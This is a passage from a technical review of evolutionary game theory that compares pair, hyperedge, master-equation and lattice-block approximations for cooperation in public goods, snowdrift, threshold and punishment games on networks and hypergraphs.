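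Symmetry can remove the limit on network size. A star of any size has only two unknowns, and large regular graphs have none because the formulas above already give the answer. Exact calculation is therefore the best choice for a linear game on a lattice of any size or on an irregular network of up to a few hundred nodes.

For a nonlinear game, a modeller can also simulate the walkers instead of solving for every set. Each run starts one walker at each node of a set S and counts the moves until all have merged. The average over many runs estimates τ_S. Only the sets that occur in the condition need to be simulated, not the billions of others. The estimate has sampling error, but it requires no closure and includes the effect of every loop.

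## Approximations that follow whole groups and neighbourhoods

Exact calculation assumes weak selection and becomes impractical for nonlinear games in groups of more than about three. Pair approximation is quick, but it treats a player's neighbours as independent of one another. Several intermediate methods still need a closure, but they apply it to a whole group, a player together with the number of its cooperating neighbours, or a block of lattice sites instead of a pair.

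### Groups in place of pairs

The hyperedge approximation of Sheng and colleagues extends pair approximation from links to groups. Each player belongs to h groups of d members and receives the sum of the payoffs from all of them. Updating is death-birth, and selection is weak.

The variables are the share of cooperators, x, and the probabilities q(j|C) and q(j|D). These are the chances that a random group of a cooperator, or of a defector, contains j cooperators among its other d − 1 members. One can count the cooperator–defector pairs in a mixed group from either side, so

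x(d − 1 − j) q(j|C) = (1 − x)(j + 1) q(j+1|D)

Since the probabilities also add up to one, only d of these numbers are independent. On an ordinary graph (d = 2) there are two, as in pair approximation, and for groups of three there are three.

The closure assumes that an individual's h groups are independent of one another once its own strategy is fixed, but it allows the members of one group to be correlated. Pair approximation can't represent this difference because its groups have only one other member.

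As before, the group probabilities settle long before x changes much. They settle at a beta-binomial distribution, in which co-players are drawn one at a time. For a cooperator's group, cooperation starts with weight Ax and defection with weight A(1 − x), where A = (d − 1)h − d. The player itself adds 1 to the weight of cooperation. Each co-player then cooperates with a probability equal to cooperation's share of the total weight, and adds 1 to the weight of its own strategy before the next is drawn. For a defector's group, the only difference is that the player itself adds 1 to the weight of defection.

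With d = 3 and h = 3, A is 3. If half the population cooperates, a cooperator's group looks like this:

| Cooperators among the two others | Well-mixed | Hyperedge approximation | Same average, but independent co-players |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 18.75% | 14.1% |
| 1 | 50% | 37.5% | 46.9% |
| 2 | 25% | 43.75% | 39.1% |

Groups are more uniform than they would be if their members were drawn independently. This matters in games such as the volunteer's dilemma, where payoffs depend on whether anyone contributes.

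The average number of cooperators follows a simpler rule, whatever the group size:

Σ j [q(j|C) − q(j|D)] = 1/(h − 1)

In each group, a cooperator has on average 1/(h − 1) more cooperating co-players than a defector (1.25 versus 0.75 in the example). Over h − 1 groups, this difference adds up to one co-player, which explains the rule b/c > h for the donation game. A competing cooperator and defector gain equally from the individual who died. Across its other h − 1 groups, the cooperator receives one extra benefit b in total, while cooperating reduces its payoff by hc.

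### A public good in groups of three

For other games we need the payoffs from whole groups. Let π_C and π_D be the average payoffs that cooperators and defectors receive from one group, and let Δ be the average payoff difference between a cooperator and a defector in the same group. Rearranging Sheng and colleagues' equation for x shows that cooperation spreads if

(h + 1)(π_C − π_D) + Δ/(h − 1) > 0

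In a public goods game, all members of a group receive the same share, so Δ is −c. With h = 3, the condition becomes π_C − π_D > c/8.

In the game with synergy or discounting from the first section, the first contributor adds b and each further one adds v times as much as the one before. A cooperator receives b/3 from its own contribution, another vb/3 if at least one co-player contributes, and another v²b/3 if both do. A defector receives b/3 if at least one co-player contributes and another vb/3 if both do.

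The 1/N test averages the condition over x with weight 1 − x, as in a well-mixed population. Averaged in this way, the group probabilities are:

| | No cooperating co-player | One | Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator's group | 32.5% | 35% | 32.5% |
| Defector's group | 62.5% | 25% | 12.5% |

A cooperator's average income from the public good is therefore (b/3)(1 + 0.675v + 0.325v²), and a defector's is (b/3)(0.375 + 0.125v). Subtracting them, and taking off the cost, gives the threshold

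b/c > 3.375 / (0.625 + 0.55v + 0.325v²)

This agrees with Sheng and colleagues' general formula for groups of three. The same calculation for the comparison test, ρ_C > ρ_D, weights every value of x equally. As h grows without limit, both thresholds approach those of a well-mixed population.

| Critical b/c | v = 0.5 | v = 1 | v = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/N test, h = 3 | 3.44 | 2.25 | 1.12 |
| 1/N test, very large h | 4.24 | 3 | 1.64 |
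| Comparison test, h = 3 | 3.88 | 2.25 | 0.97 |
| Comparison test, very large h | 5.14 | 3 | 1.29 |
| Contributing pays if nobody else does | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Contributing pays if both others do | 12 | 3 | 0.75 |

The last two rows give the conditions for a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Universal defection stops being an equilibrium when b/c exceeds 3, and universal cooperation becomes one when b/c exceeds 3/v². In the linear game, both values equal the well-mixed fixation threshold. In nonlinear games they differ from it, because each Nash condition depends on the gain from contributing at only one number of contributing co-players, while a takeover passes through every number from zero to two. In the well-mixed limit, the 1/N test weights the gains with zero, one and two contributing co-players by 3, 2 and 1, so the threshold is 18/(3 + 2v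 + v²).

The 1/N fixation test selects a single threshold from the range between the two Nash values. Sheng and colleagues credit this to spatial structure, but the well-mixed population also has a single threshold under the same test. Structure lowers the threshold, sometimes below the range. With v = 0.9, the Nash values are 3 and 3.70, the well-mixed threshold is 3.21, and the threshold for h = 3 is 2.44. Between 2.44 and 3, cooperation passes the test even though every player would earn more by defecting, whatever the others did.

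### When to use the hyperedge approximation

For linear games, ordinary pair approximation is enough. Deriving the threshold in the linear public goods game, dh/(h + 1), requires only the average number of cooperating co-players. The extra variables are useful when payoffs are nonlinear and groups have three or more members. The approximation then has only d variables for any population size, whereas the number of equations in an exact calculation grows with the population.

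A second use of the approximation is to model copying that depends on a whole group. Suppose a strategy with j adherents in a group attracts an individual with weight j^(1+λw) instead of j, so that people conform to the majority if λ is positive and prefer novelty if it is negative. Nobody then inherits a strategy from one particular person, so a random walk cannot trace ancestry. In the donation game with c = 1, groups of three and h = 3, the approximation predicts that the threshold for the 1/N test rises from 3 to about 3.14 for λ = 1 and falls to about 2.86 for λ = −1. The comparison test is unchanged, because conformity hurts a lone defector as much as a lone cooperator.

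Sheng and colleagues checked the method against two million simulated runs per setting, using w = 0.01 and populations of just under 100. It matched the simulations on random regular hypergraphs and on a hypergraph that branches like a tree. In the main text, they also call the approximation accurate for hypergraphs on which some individuals belong to many more groups than others. In the supplement, however, they report discrepancies for these hypergraphs and describe the predicted threshold only as a necessary condition for cooperation.

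These hypergraphs have few short loops, so the tests do not show how well the method works when groups overlap heavily. On a square lattice where every node organises a game, everyone belongs to five groups of five, and the hypergraph formula dh/(h + 1) would give a threshold of 4.17, whereas the exact value is 3.57. The formula does not apply to the lattice because neighbouring games share two members and players can copy only their direct neighbours.

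### Counting cooperating neighbours

All the thresholds so far assume weak selection. Takiguchi and Nemoto (2024), in *Approximate master equations for the spatial public goods game*, use a closure that works at any selection strength. Each node plays one linear public goods game with its k neighbours, each cooperator contributes 1, and strategies spread by pairwise comparison. The noise in copying is 1/w. Without noise, a player copies a neighbour only if the neighbour earned more, and with very large noise, payoffs hardly affect copying.

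The method sorts individuals by strategy and by how many of their neighbours cooperate. C_m is the share of the population that cooperates and has m cooperating neighbours, and D_m is the share that defects and has m cooperating neighbours. Since m runs from 0 to k, there are 2(k + 1) variables, or ten when k = 4. A player's class determines its payoff, which is r(m + 1)/(k + 1) − 1 for a cooperator and rm/(k + 1) for a defector.

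Three kinds of event move an individual from one class to another:

- It changes its own strategy, which moves it between C_m and D_m.
- A defecting neighbour starts to cooperate, which raises m by one.
- A cooperating neighbour starts to defect, which lowers m by one.

Each kind of event can bring individuals into a class or take them out of it, so the equation for each variable has six terms. For example, a cooperator with two cooperating neighbours out of four picks a defecting neighbour with probability 1/2. The chance of copying that neighbour depends on its payoff, which depends on how many cooperators are next to it. A defector with three cooperating neighbours is three times as likely to be the one picked as a defector with one, because it is next to three times as many cooperators. The average copying probability therefore weights each D_m by m.

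The closure assumes that this average is the same for every cooperator, whatever its own m. It also assumes that all defecting neighbours of cooperators switch at the same average rate. This is reasonable on a large random regular graph, but in a network with many triangles, two neighbours share other neighbours, so their counts rise and fall together.

Takiguchi and Hasegawa (2026), in *Analytical Framework for the Approximate Master Equation*, show that these equations reduce to pair approximation if the number of cooperating neighbours follows a binomial distribution with probability q(C|C) for cooperators and q(C|D) for defectors. If the probability is x for everyone, the equations reduce to a model without correlations.

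They also rewrite the equations in terms of averages of m, m², m³ and so on. Stopping at m² gave the same steady states as pair approximation, so they conclude that pair approximation captures only the mean and variance of the neighbour counts. For a model of a recurring disease on a graph with k = 4, including m³ brought the result close to both the full equations and simulations.

For two-player games under weak selection, the additional variables made little difference. In a prisoner's dilemma with k = 4, 100,000 nodes and w = 1/300, the second-order result, the full equations and the simulations gave nearly the same decline in cooperation. The full method is therefore more useful when selection is stronger. It also tracks quantities that pair approximation can only estimate, such as the share of defectors with no cooperating neighbour, which the volunteer's dilemma depends on.

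### Phase boundaries from no noise to large noise

Without noise, only the order of payoffs matters. Take k = 4, and consider a cooperator next to a defector. Up to three of the cooperator's neighbours cooperate, and between one and four of the defector's do, which makes 16 combinations. The cooperator earns more only if its game has enough additional contributors:

| Synergy factor | Extra contributors needed | Combinations in which the cooperator earns more |
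|---|---|---|
| 5/3 to 2.5 | 3 | 1 of 16 |
| 2.5 to 5 | 2 | 3 of 16 |
| Above 5 | 1 | 6 of 16 |

When r is below 5/3, the cooperator never earns more than the defector, so cooperators die out at any level of noise. The same players win throughout each range of r, so the share of cooperators changes only in jumps at the boundaries between ranges.

Takiguchi and Nemoto solved the equations numerically and compared them with simulations on random regular graphs with k = 4 and N = 100,000, starting from 50% cooperators. Without noise, the extinction threshold for cooperators was r = 2.5 in both the equations and the simulations, half the well-mixed threshold of 5. Above 2.5, cooperators and defectors coexist, unlike in a well-mixed population.

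Without noise, defectors survive however large r is. A defector whose four neighbours all cooperate earns 4r/5, while each of those neighbours has one defector in its game and earns 4r/5 − 1, so a neighbour copies the defector. Two adjacent defectors each earn only 3r/5, which is less than the cooperators next to them earn if r is above 5. One of the two then switches back to cooperating, and since it can be either, the cluster wanders through the graph.

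When two such clusters meet, they can merge into one. On a finite graph, clusters keep merging until only one is left, and the share of defectors falls in proportion to 1/t until then. The master equations don't reproduce this slow decline because they describe an infinite tree, on which two clusters may never meet. A simulation that stops too early would also overestimate how many defectors remain.

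As noise increases, the range in which both strategies coexist narrows. When noise is very large, this range disappears, leaving a single boundary at r = k + 1 = 5, the same value that pair approximation gives for pairwise comparison. Takiguchi and Nemoto derive this result directly from the equations. In a finite population with very large noise, however, the starting share of cooperators has more effect than r on which strategy takes over.

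The equations agreed with the simulations at zero noise and at large noise, but between these extremes the agreement was mostly qualitative. At low but nonzero noise, the simulations showed a sharp phase boundary near r = 4 that is missing from the solutions of the equations. Takiguchi and Nemoto attribute the difference to the finite size of the simulated graphs and the limited accuracy of the closure.

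### Why their mean-field model always favours defectors

Takiguchi and Nemoto write that cooperators cannot survive in a well-mixed population at any r. This conflicts with the standard result that cooperation takes over when r exceeds the group size, because they set up the comparison differently.

Their mean-field model keeps the two competing players next to each other and draws only the other k − 1 members of each player's game at random. The cooperator counts as a contributor in both games, so each game has (k − 1)x + 1 contributors on average, and the two players receive the same benefit. The cooperator has contributed 1 and the defector nothing, so the cooperator's payoff minus the defector's is −1 for every r.

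In the usual well-mixed model, the two players come from separate random groups. The cooperator's group has one more contributor on average, the cooperator itself, so the payoff difference is r/(k + 1) − 1. This is positive when r exceeds k + 1.

The apparent effect of the network depends on the baseline. If the baseline is the mean-field model, any survival of cooperators looks like an effect of the network. Compared with the usual baseline of r = 5, the network lets cooperators survive at values of r below 5 when noise is low, but does not change the threshold when noise is very large.

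### Overlapping games and more strategies

The same equations can describe overlapping games, where every node organises a game, but each payoff then also depends on the neighbours' counts. For k = 4, calculating one copying probability directly can involve up to 5⁷, or 78,125, combinations of counts. A program can shorten the calculation by adding up the contributors first, because linear payoffs depend only on their total number.

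Overlap also affects whether a lone defector survives. A defector surrounded by cooperators receives shares of 20 contributions, while a neighbouring cooperator receives shares of 23 and pays a total cost of 5. The cooperator earns more if 3r/5 > 5, so without noise, defectors disappear when r is above 25/3, or about 8.3. Small wandering clusters of defectors remain between r = 6.25 and 8.3. Takiguchi and Nemoto point out that an earlier simulation study had classified this range as full cooperation.

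The method needs a variable for each combination of a player's own strategy and its neighbours' strategies. For four neighbours, the number of variables rises from 10 with two strategies to 45 with three and 140 with four. The equations are still easy to solve numerically, but a short formula is unlikely.

### Correcting pair approximation for triangles

None of these closures accounts for loops. *Extended Pair Approximation of Evolutionary Game on Complex Networks* (Morita, 2008) adds a correction for triangles in two-player games. If a cooperator and a defector are neighbours, a third player next to one of them is also next to the other with probability κ, the clustering coefficient. Its strategy then depends on both of theirs. Morita estimates the frequency of such triangles from the frequencies of their three pairs, and uses ordinary pair approximation when the third player is next to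 only one of the two.

Under birth-death updating, the correction amounts to replacing the degree k with a smaller effective degree:

k′ = k − κ(k − 1)

With k = 4 and κ = 0.5, k′ is 2.5. In the replicator equation on graphs, fewer neighbours mean a larger shift in whichever direction the game already favours.

Morita's examples are snowdrift-like games in which two cooperators earn 0.7 each, two defectors earn nothing and a defector earns 1 against a cooperator. The formula predicts that raising κ from 0 to 0.5 increases the share of cooperators from 64% to 86% if a cooperator earns 0.4 against a defector, but lowers it from 30% to zero if the cooperator earns 0.2. The formula fitted simulations with 10,000 players well, with some deviation at high clustering that Morita suspects comes from longer loops.

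Morita concludes that more clustering is equivalent to fewer neighbours, but this cannot hold for every update rule. Under death-birth updating, cooperation in the donation game is favoured only if b/c > k, where k is the number of neighbours, so fewer neighbours would lower the threshold. The exact calculation shows that clustering leaves this threshold unchanged.

The same paper covers graphs with unequal degrees. A link is more likely to lead to a node with many links, so Morita replaces k in the equation for pairs with the average degree at the end of a random link, ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩. On a random graph with an average degree of 4, this is 5. The probability that a neighbour cooperates is then higher by 1/4 for a cooperator than for a defector, instead of by 1/3. The correction matched simulations on random graphs but did worse on scale-free networks. There, players with few neighbours had more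 uniform neighbourhoods than players with many, and a single average leaves out this difference.

### Blocks of lattice sites

A more general way to include loops is to track small blocks of the lattice, as Szabó and Fáth (2007) explain in *Evolutionary games on graphs*. On a square lattice, the smallest block that contains a loop has 2 × 2 sites. With two strategies, this block has 16 possible arrangements, but symmetry leaves only five independent numbers to track.

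When one player copies another, its chance of doing so depends on sites outside the block. One estimates the frequency of a larger cluster by joining blocks where they overlap. For example, two 2 × 2 blocks that share a column form a 3 × 2 block, whose frequency is approximately

(frequency of the left block × frequency of the right block) / frequency of the shared pair

Ordinary pair approximation uses the same formula, with pairs in place of blocks and one shared site in place of the shared pair. Unlike pairs, 2 × 2 blocks include the lattice's four-node loops directly. When blocks are joined, the estimated frequencies of the larger clusters may not add up to one, but Szabó and Fáth report that this usually causes no difficulty.

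The number of possible arrangements grows exponentially with the number of sites in the block. A 3 × 3 block has 512 arrangements, or 102 if we count rotations and reflections as one. A 4 × 4 block has 65,536. In 2007, Szabó and Fáth put the practical limit at 3 × 3, and only for fairly simple update rules.

The amount of computation also depends on the rules of the game. If each node plays one game with its four neighbours, the payoffs of two adjacent players depend on eight sites. If every node organises a game, they depend on 18 sites, which have 262,144 possible arrangements of strategies.

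### Stronger selection on lattices

Physicists have used these methods mostly at selection strengths where weak-selection formulas don't apply. *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game on a square lattice* (Szabó and Tőke, 1998) combined simulations with cluster approximations. *Phase diagrams for an evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma game on two-dimensional lattices* (Szabó, Vukov and Szolnoki, 2005) systematically tested blocks of different sizes. In the 2005 paper's game, two cooperators earn 1 each, a defector earns b against a cooperator, and the other payoffs are zero or slightly negative. Cooperators survive if the temptation b is below a critical value.

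In their simulations on the square lattice, the critical value was highest at a noise of about 0.32 and fell towards 1 as the noise became very small or very large. Moderate noise thus helped cooperators. Pair approximation predicts that the critical value rises to 2 as noise vanishes, so it gets the direction of the effect wrong at low noise. Approximations using 2 × 2 and 3 × 3 blocks both reproduced the peak, and the larger blocks came closer to the simulations.

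The best block depends on the lattice. On the kagome lattice, in which triangles share corners, cooperators did best without noise and survived up to b = 1.5. Clusters of three and five sites predicted this value correctly. In another structure, made of groups of four fully connected players joined by single links, four-site blocks overestimated cooperation. Eight-site blocks, which cover two neighbouring groups and the link between them, fitted well at noise below 0.3. So a block should include both the loops and the connections between them.

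*Phase transitions and volunteering in spatial public goods games* (Szabó and Hauert, 2002) gives a clear example of how far off pair approximation can be for multiplayer games. Szabó and Hauert simulated the linear public goods game on square lattices of 400 × 400 to 2,000 × 2,000 sites. Each player's payoff came from one game with its four neighbours, the noise was 0.1, and switching strategy had a small cost.

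| Method | Value of r above which cooperators survive |
|---|---|
| Well-mixed population | 5 |
| Simulation on the lattice | 4.526 |
| Pair approximation | 2.694 |

The lattice helped cooperators only a little. Pair approximation overestimated the reduction in the threshold by a factor of almost five. Just above the simulated threshold, cooperators lived in isolated colonies that moved, split and merged. Szabó and Hauert attributed the error to correlations among more than two sites and expected four-site blocks to do better.

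Pair approximation was much more accurate in the same paper when players could also be "loners", who stay out of the game for a fixed income of 1. Defectors exploit cooperators, loners do better than defectors, and cooperators return once most players have left the game. All three strategies coexisted from r = 2 to about 4.6, and pair approximation described their frequencies reasonably well over this range.

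In *Phase diagrams for three-strategy evolutionary prisoner's dilemma games on regular graphs* (2009), the two-site approximation gave a reliable overall picture of which strategies coexist on random regular graphs, but it overestimated the temptation at which cooperators lose to defectors.

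## How structure changes the prediction for different games

On large regular graphs, structure either lowers the threshold of the linear public goods game or leaves it unchanged, depending on the update rule. With nonlinear payoffs, structure can also lead fewer individuals to cooperate than in a well-mixed population.

### Snowdrift games with two players

*Models of cooperation based on the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Snowdrift game* (Doebeli and Hauert, 2005) gives the share of cooperators in a well-mixed snowdrift game as 1 − c/(2b − c), where b is the benefit and c is the cost that two cooperators split. Hauert and Doebeli (2004) simulated the game on lattices in *Spatial structure often inhibits the evolution of cooperation in the snowdrift game* and often found fewer cooperators than this formula predicts. Most people had expected lattices to help cooperators because they were known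 to do so in the prisoner's dilemma, which is a harsher game.

In a spatial prisoner's dilemma, cooperators survive in compact clusters where they mostly meet one another. In the snowdrift game, each player does best by doing the opposite of its partner, which works against such clusters. Doebeli and Hauert note that structure promotes cooperation only if cooperators meet one another more often than they would by chance, which may not happen in the snowdrift game.

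The replicator equation on graphs gives a similar result for pairwise comparison under weak selection. For the snowdrift game, its shift m is (b − 1.5c)/(k − 2), which is negative exactly when fewer than half of a well-mixed population would cooperate. The graph therefore pushes the equilibrium away from one half, and with four neighbours per node it doubles the distance. A well-mixed cooperator share of 40% then falls to 30%, a share of 25% or less falls to zero, and a share of 75% or more rises to 100%. Under death-birth updating, m is positive whenever b exceeds c, so the graph always raises the cooperator share.

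### Snowdrift games in larger groups

In *Spatial effects in social dilemmas*, Hauert (2006) ran the same comparison for groups of up to nine on a lattice with eight neighbours per node. Each payoff came from one game with co-players sampled from these neighbours. The games were the ones with synergy (v above 1) or discounting (v below 1) described in the first section. Under the main update rule, an individual picks a random neighbour and copies it only if that neighbour earned more, with a probability proportional to the difference. Selection is therefore far from weak, and the results come from simulation.

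The table shows four games in groups of five. In the first three, half of a well-mixed population cooperates.

| v | cd/b | Well-mixed | Lattice, comparison with one neighbour | Lattice, birth-death | Lattice, death-birth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0625 | 50% | About a third | Above 50% | Above 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.316 | 50% | About 50% | Above 50% | Above 50% |
| 0.8 | 0.656 | 50% | Only patches of defectors remain | Above 50% | Above 50% |
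| 0.9 | 1.15 | 0% | About a third | About 18% | About 90% |

When individuals compare themselves with one neighbour, the lattice reduces cooperation if later contributions add little, and increases it if they add almost as much as the first. High costs also make the lattice more harmful to cooperation. Under death-birth updating, the region of parameters where the lattice reduces cooperation almost disappears.

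When v = 0, the game is a volunteer's dilemma in which each member's benefit is 16 times the cost. With one game per node and all neighbours taking part, a volunteer always earns less than the defector next to it. Hauert's groups contain only four of the eight neighbours, so a defector's group includes a given volunteering neighbour half the time. This helps explain why volunteers decline there but don't vanish.

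In the volunteer's dilemma, cooperators formed thin filaments, and groups with an intermediate number of cooperators were more common than under random grouping. At v = 0.5, the groups were clearly more uniform than random ones, but the share of cooperators hardly changed. Clustering therefore does not guarantee more cooperation, because defectors next to a cluster also benefit from it.

With linear payoffs, cooperators on this lattice survived once the synergy factor reached about 2.5, half the threshold of 5 in a well-mixed population. In games where a well-mixed population has a tipping point, cooperators on the lattice could take over from a much smaller starting share.

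### When everyone must contribute

Li and colleagues analysed the strictest threshold game, in which each of the d members receives b only if all of them contribute, and every cooperator loses c either way. They used overlapping games, death-birth updating and pair approximation under weak selection.

In a well-mixed population, cooperators increase if bx^(d−1) > c. There is always a tipping point when b exceeds c, and full defection is always stable. On the graph, Li and colleagues' equation simplifies to

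b q(C|C)^(d−1) > c(d − 1)/(d − 2)

The probability q(C|C) that a cooperator's neighbour cooperates is higher than x, which makes complete groups more common. But the right-hand side is also higher, by a third in groups of five. This is because a cooperator's payoff affects selection only where the cooperator competes with a defector, and a defector that close makes some of the cooperator's groups fail.

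For groups of five on a graph with four neighbours per node, the two effects combine as follows:

| b/c | Share of cooperators needed at the start, well-mixed | Share needed on the graph |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 96% | Cooperators always die out |
| 2 | 84% | 86% |
| 10 | 56% | 41% |
| 110 | 31% | Cooperators always take over |

Li and colleagues conclude that structure does not always benefit cooperation when payoffs are nonlinear. The harm is limited because the graph raises the tipping point only when b/c is below about 2.24, and a well-mixed population then needs at least 82% cooperators initially. To guarantee that cooperators take over from any starting frequency, b/c must exceed 108 in groups of five and 1,280 in groups of six.

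The fixation probabilities, however, suggest that the graph helps cooperation, since ρ_C exceeds ρ_D if b/c is above 4.46 on the graph and above 5 in a large well-mixed population. These thresholds are the same as in the volunteer's dilemma. In both games, if everyone in a group swaps strategy, a defector who becomes a cooperator gains b − c if the whole group had defected and loses c otherwise, so the same structure coefficient decides both. With one game per node, the simulated thresholds for the volunteer's dilemma therefore apply here too, as does the disadvantage on lattices with six or eight neighbours.

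Synergy is a milder form of the requirement that everyone contribute. Li, Wu and Wang (2014) argued in *Cooperation with both synergistic and local interactions can be worse than each alone* that synergy and local interaction, which each help cooperation, can do worse together than either does alone. The general equation of Li and colleagues shows where the two conflict. In groups of five where each further contributor adds twice as much as the last (v = 2), rare cooperators spread if b/c is above 1.65 on the graph, compared with 5 in a well-mixed population. But the b/c above which universal cooperation resists rare defectors is slightly higher on the graph, at 0.315 compared with 0.313. At v = 3, these last two thresholds are 0.069 and 0.062.

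The graph therefore weakens established cooperation once each contributor adds roughly twice as much as the one before. On this measure, structure and synergy together do slightly worse than synergy alone but far better than structure alone, which has a threshold of 3.57.

### Which peers an individual consults

So far, each comparison between games has also involved a different graph or update rule. *A unified framework for imitation dynamics on higher-order networks* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) holds the structure fixed and varies the update rule. Every individual belongs to h groups of d members and averages its payoffs over them. To update its strategy, it picks s of its groups at random and q co-players from each. It then copies one of these sq peers with probability proportional to exp(wπ), where π is the peer's average payoff and w is the strength of selection, regardless of its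 own payoff. The derivation extends pair approximation to groups and assumes weak selection.

For a given hypergraph, s and q enter the condition for ρ_C > ρ_D only through one number:

D = (sq − q)/(sq − 1)

D, which Lin and colleagues call information diversity, is the probability that two of the consulted peers, picked at random, come from different groups. It is 0 if all peers come from one group and 1 if each comes from a different group. Two rules with the same D have the same effect in every game. For instance, consulting two peers in each of four groups is equivalent to consulting three in each of five.

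The structure coefficients have the form ηF_j + G_j, where F_j and G_j depend on h and d but not on the rule, and

η = 1 + h(d − 1) / [(1/D − 1)(h − 1)(d − 1) + 1]

When D is 0, η is 1. It rises with D up to h(d − 1) + 1.

Lin and colleagues apply this to three games. The first is the linear public goods game. The second is the many-player snowdrift game, which, as Santos, Santos and Pacheco define it, is the volunteer's dilemma with a shared cost. The third is a threshold game, in which contributions are multiplied by r and shared, but everyone loses the amount c they started with if too few members contribute. The table gives thresholds for individuals who belong to six groups of four, with few mutants at the start. The threshold game requires two contributors.

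| Peers consulted | D | Linear game, r | Snowdrift game, b/c | Threshold game, r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-mixed population | – | 4 | 2.08 | 2 |
| Two or more, all from one group | 0 | 4 | 2.17 | 1.95 |
| All 18 co-players | 0.88 | 3.43 | 1.81 | 1.57 |
| One from each of two groups | 1 | 3.37 | 1.77 | 1.53 |

If all peers come from one group, the same hypergraph does not change the prediction for the linear game, slightly hinders cooperation in the snowdrift game and slightly helps it in the threshold game. If the peers come from different groups, the hypergraph helps cooperation in all three games. Lin and colleagues found the same change from hindering to helping in the snowdrift game across several values of h.

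In the linear game, the threshold for cooperation depends on whether the peers competing to be copied come from the same group. When a cooperator and a defector from the same group compete, both receive the same share of that group's pool. In each of its other h − 1 groups, the cooperator benefits from its own contribution and has on average 1/(h − 1) more cooperating co-players than the defector. In total, it receives shares of h more contributions than the defector, worth hrc/d, and pays hc, so it earns more only if r exceeds d, as in a well-mixed population. When the two competitors come from different groups, the cooperator's contributions no longer directly benefit the defector, and the threshold falls below d.

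The rule changes who competes with whom, as switching from pairwise comparison to death-birth updating does on an ordinary graph. Individuals do not make better decisions when D is high, so the name "information diversity" is slightly misleading.

The connection is exact if individuals also count themselves among the candidates. The denominator of D then becomes sq + 1, because an individual shares a group with every peer it consults. Pairwise comparison is the case s = q = 1, for which D is 0, so its thresholds are in the second row of the table. This explains why the threshold in the linear game does not change. It is also consistent with Hauert's finding that comparison with one neighbour was the worst of three rules for snowdrift games, although Hauert measured equilibrium shares under stronger selection.

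Cooperation does best when an individual consults one co-player from each of two groups, and slightly worse when it consults all 18 co-players. Whether it consults one group or several makes most of the difference. D is at least one half whenever an individual ignores its own payoff and consults co-players from two or more groups.

Lin and colleagues also prove that, on any regular hypergraph their approximation covers, a higher D keeps every social dilemma in which selection already favoured cooperation and adds more. Different graphs cannot always be ranked this way. Simulations with ten million runs per setting agreed with the predicted thresholds, and the order of the rules stayed the same when w rose from 0.01 to 0.1.

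Results for irregular hypergraphs, including networks of US Senate committees and of drug classes, had to come from simulation alone. A higher D lowered the thresholds there too. On a hypergraph with very unequal group sizes, consulting two peers in each of two groups instead of two peers in one group lowered the threshold by 11.6% in the linear game, 13.3% in the snowdrift game and 14.0% in the threshold game. It is an open question whether the ranking holds for every game on such networks.

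### Punishing defectors

When a game has a third strategy, a graph can produce outcomes that a well-mixed population never reaches. Wang, Perc and Szolnoki added punishers to the linear public goods game. They assumed overlapping games, pairwise-comparison updating and weak selection, and used pair approximation. Under pairwise comparison, any difference from the well-mixed population comes from the punishment.

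In peer punishment, punishers contribute c, as cooperators do, and give up α to punish each defector among their co-players. Each defector loses β for every punisher among its co-players. Ordinary cooperators benefit from the punishment without contributing to it, which makes them second-order free-riders.

In a well-mixed population, full defection is stable no matter how large the fine is. When punishers are rare, a defector hardly ever meets one, while each punisher loses payoff by punishing almost everyone it meets.

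On a graph with four neighbours per node, some of a punisher's neighbours punish too. A player meets 20 co-players over its five games, counting repeated meetings. A defector next to a rare punisher meets punishers three times on average, through that punisher and the punisher's own neighbours. The punisher also meets other punishers three times on average, and defectors 17 times. It loses 5c − rc on the public good compared with the defector, so punishers spread if

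3β > 17α + 5c − rc

This is Wang, Perc and Szolnoki's threshold for k = 4. In their example, with r = 3, c = 1 and α = 0.7, the fine has to exceed 4.63 for defection to die out, leaving cooperators and punishers.

Weaker punishment has different effects, which depend on the fine:

| Fine β | Well-mixed population | Graph, k = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.10 | Defection always wins | Defection always wins |
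| 0.10 to 0.24 | Punishers can win if common enough | Defection always wins |
| 0.24 to 0.90 | Punishers can win if common enough | Punishers can win, but need a larger starting share |
| 0.90 to 4.63 | Punishers can win if common enough | Punishers can win from a smaller starting share |
| Above 4.63 | Punishers can win if common enough | Defection always dies out |

The graph therefore hinders mild punishment and helps severe punishment. The condition for ending defection is demanding, since a fine of 4.63 is more than six times the cost of imposing it.

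Once defectors are gone, cooperators and punishers earn the same, and their shares drift at random. With a fine of 5, rare defectors can return only if fewer than about 2.4% of the population are punishers. In a finite population, drift will eventually push punishers below this threshold unless they take over the whole population first, so defection may not be gone for good.

In pool punishment, a punisher pays α into a fund in every game, whether or not anyone defects, and a defector loses β in every game that includes at least one punisher. The payoff is nonlinear because a second punisher adds nothing to the fine. A defector next to a rare punisher pays the fine in two games, the one it organises and the one the punisher organises, while the punisher pays into the fund in all five of its games. Punishers therefore spread among defectors if 2β > 5α + 5c − rc, which requires a fine above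 2.75 in the same example.

Defection does not die out in this case. Cooperators replace the punishers because they avoid the cost α. Defectors then replace the cooperators, and punishers can spread again. In a well-mixed population the cycle never starts, because rare punishers cannot spread among defectors.

Wang, Perc and Szolnoki compared both results with earlier simulations at w = 2, where selection is strong. At low cost and high fines, the simulations also showed a region without defectors under peer punishment and a cycle under pool punishment, but the boundaries differed from those given by the formulas. The formulas predict which outcomes are possible more reliably than they predict the fine a real population would need.

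### Groups of different sizes

Most models assume that all groups have the same size. *Emergence of cooperation in nonlinear higher-order public goods games* (Llabrés, Sadekar and colleagues, 2026) mixes games of two and three players, with a fraction θ of the games having three. The synergy or discounting factor v is v₂ for pairs and v₃ for groups of three.

In a well-mixed population, the difference between the average payoffs of cooperators and defectors is

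g(x) = (1 − θ)[(b/2)(1 − x + v₂x) − c] + θ[(b/3)(1 − x + v₃x)² − c]

g(x) steadily falls if benefits are discounted in both kinds of game, and steadily rises if they are synergistic in both. In either case there is at most one interior equilibrium, as when all groups have the same size. If benefits are discounted in one kind and synergistic in the other, g(x) can first fall and then rise, which allows two interior equilibria. Llabrés and colleagues prove that two is the maximum for any pair of group sizes.

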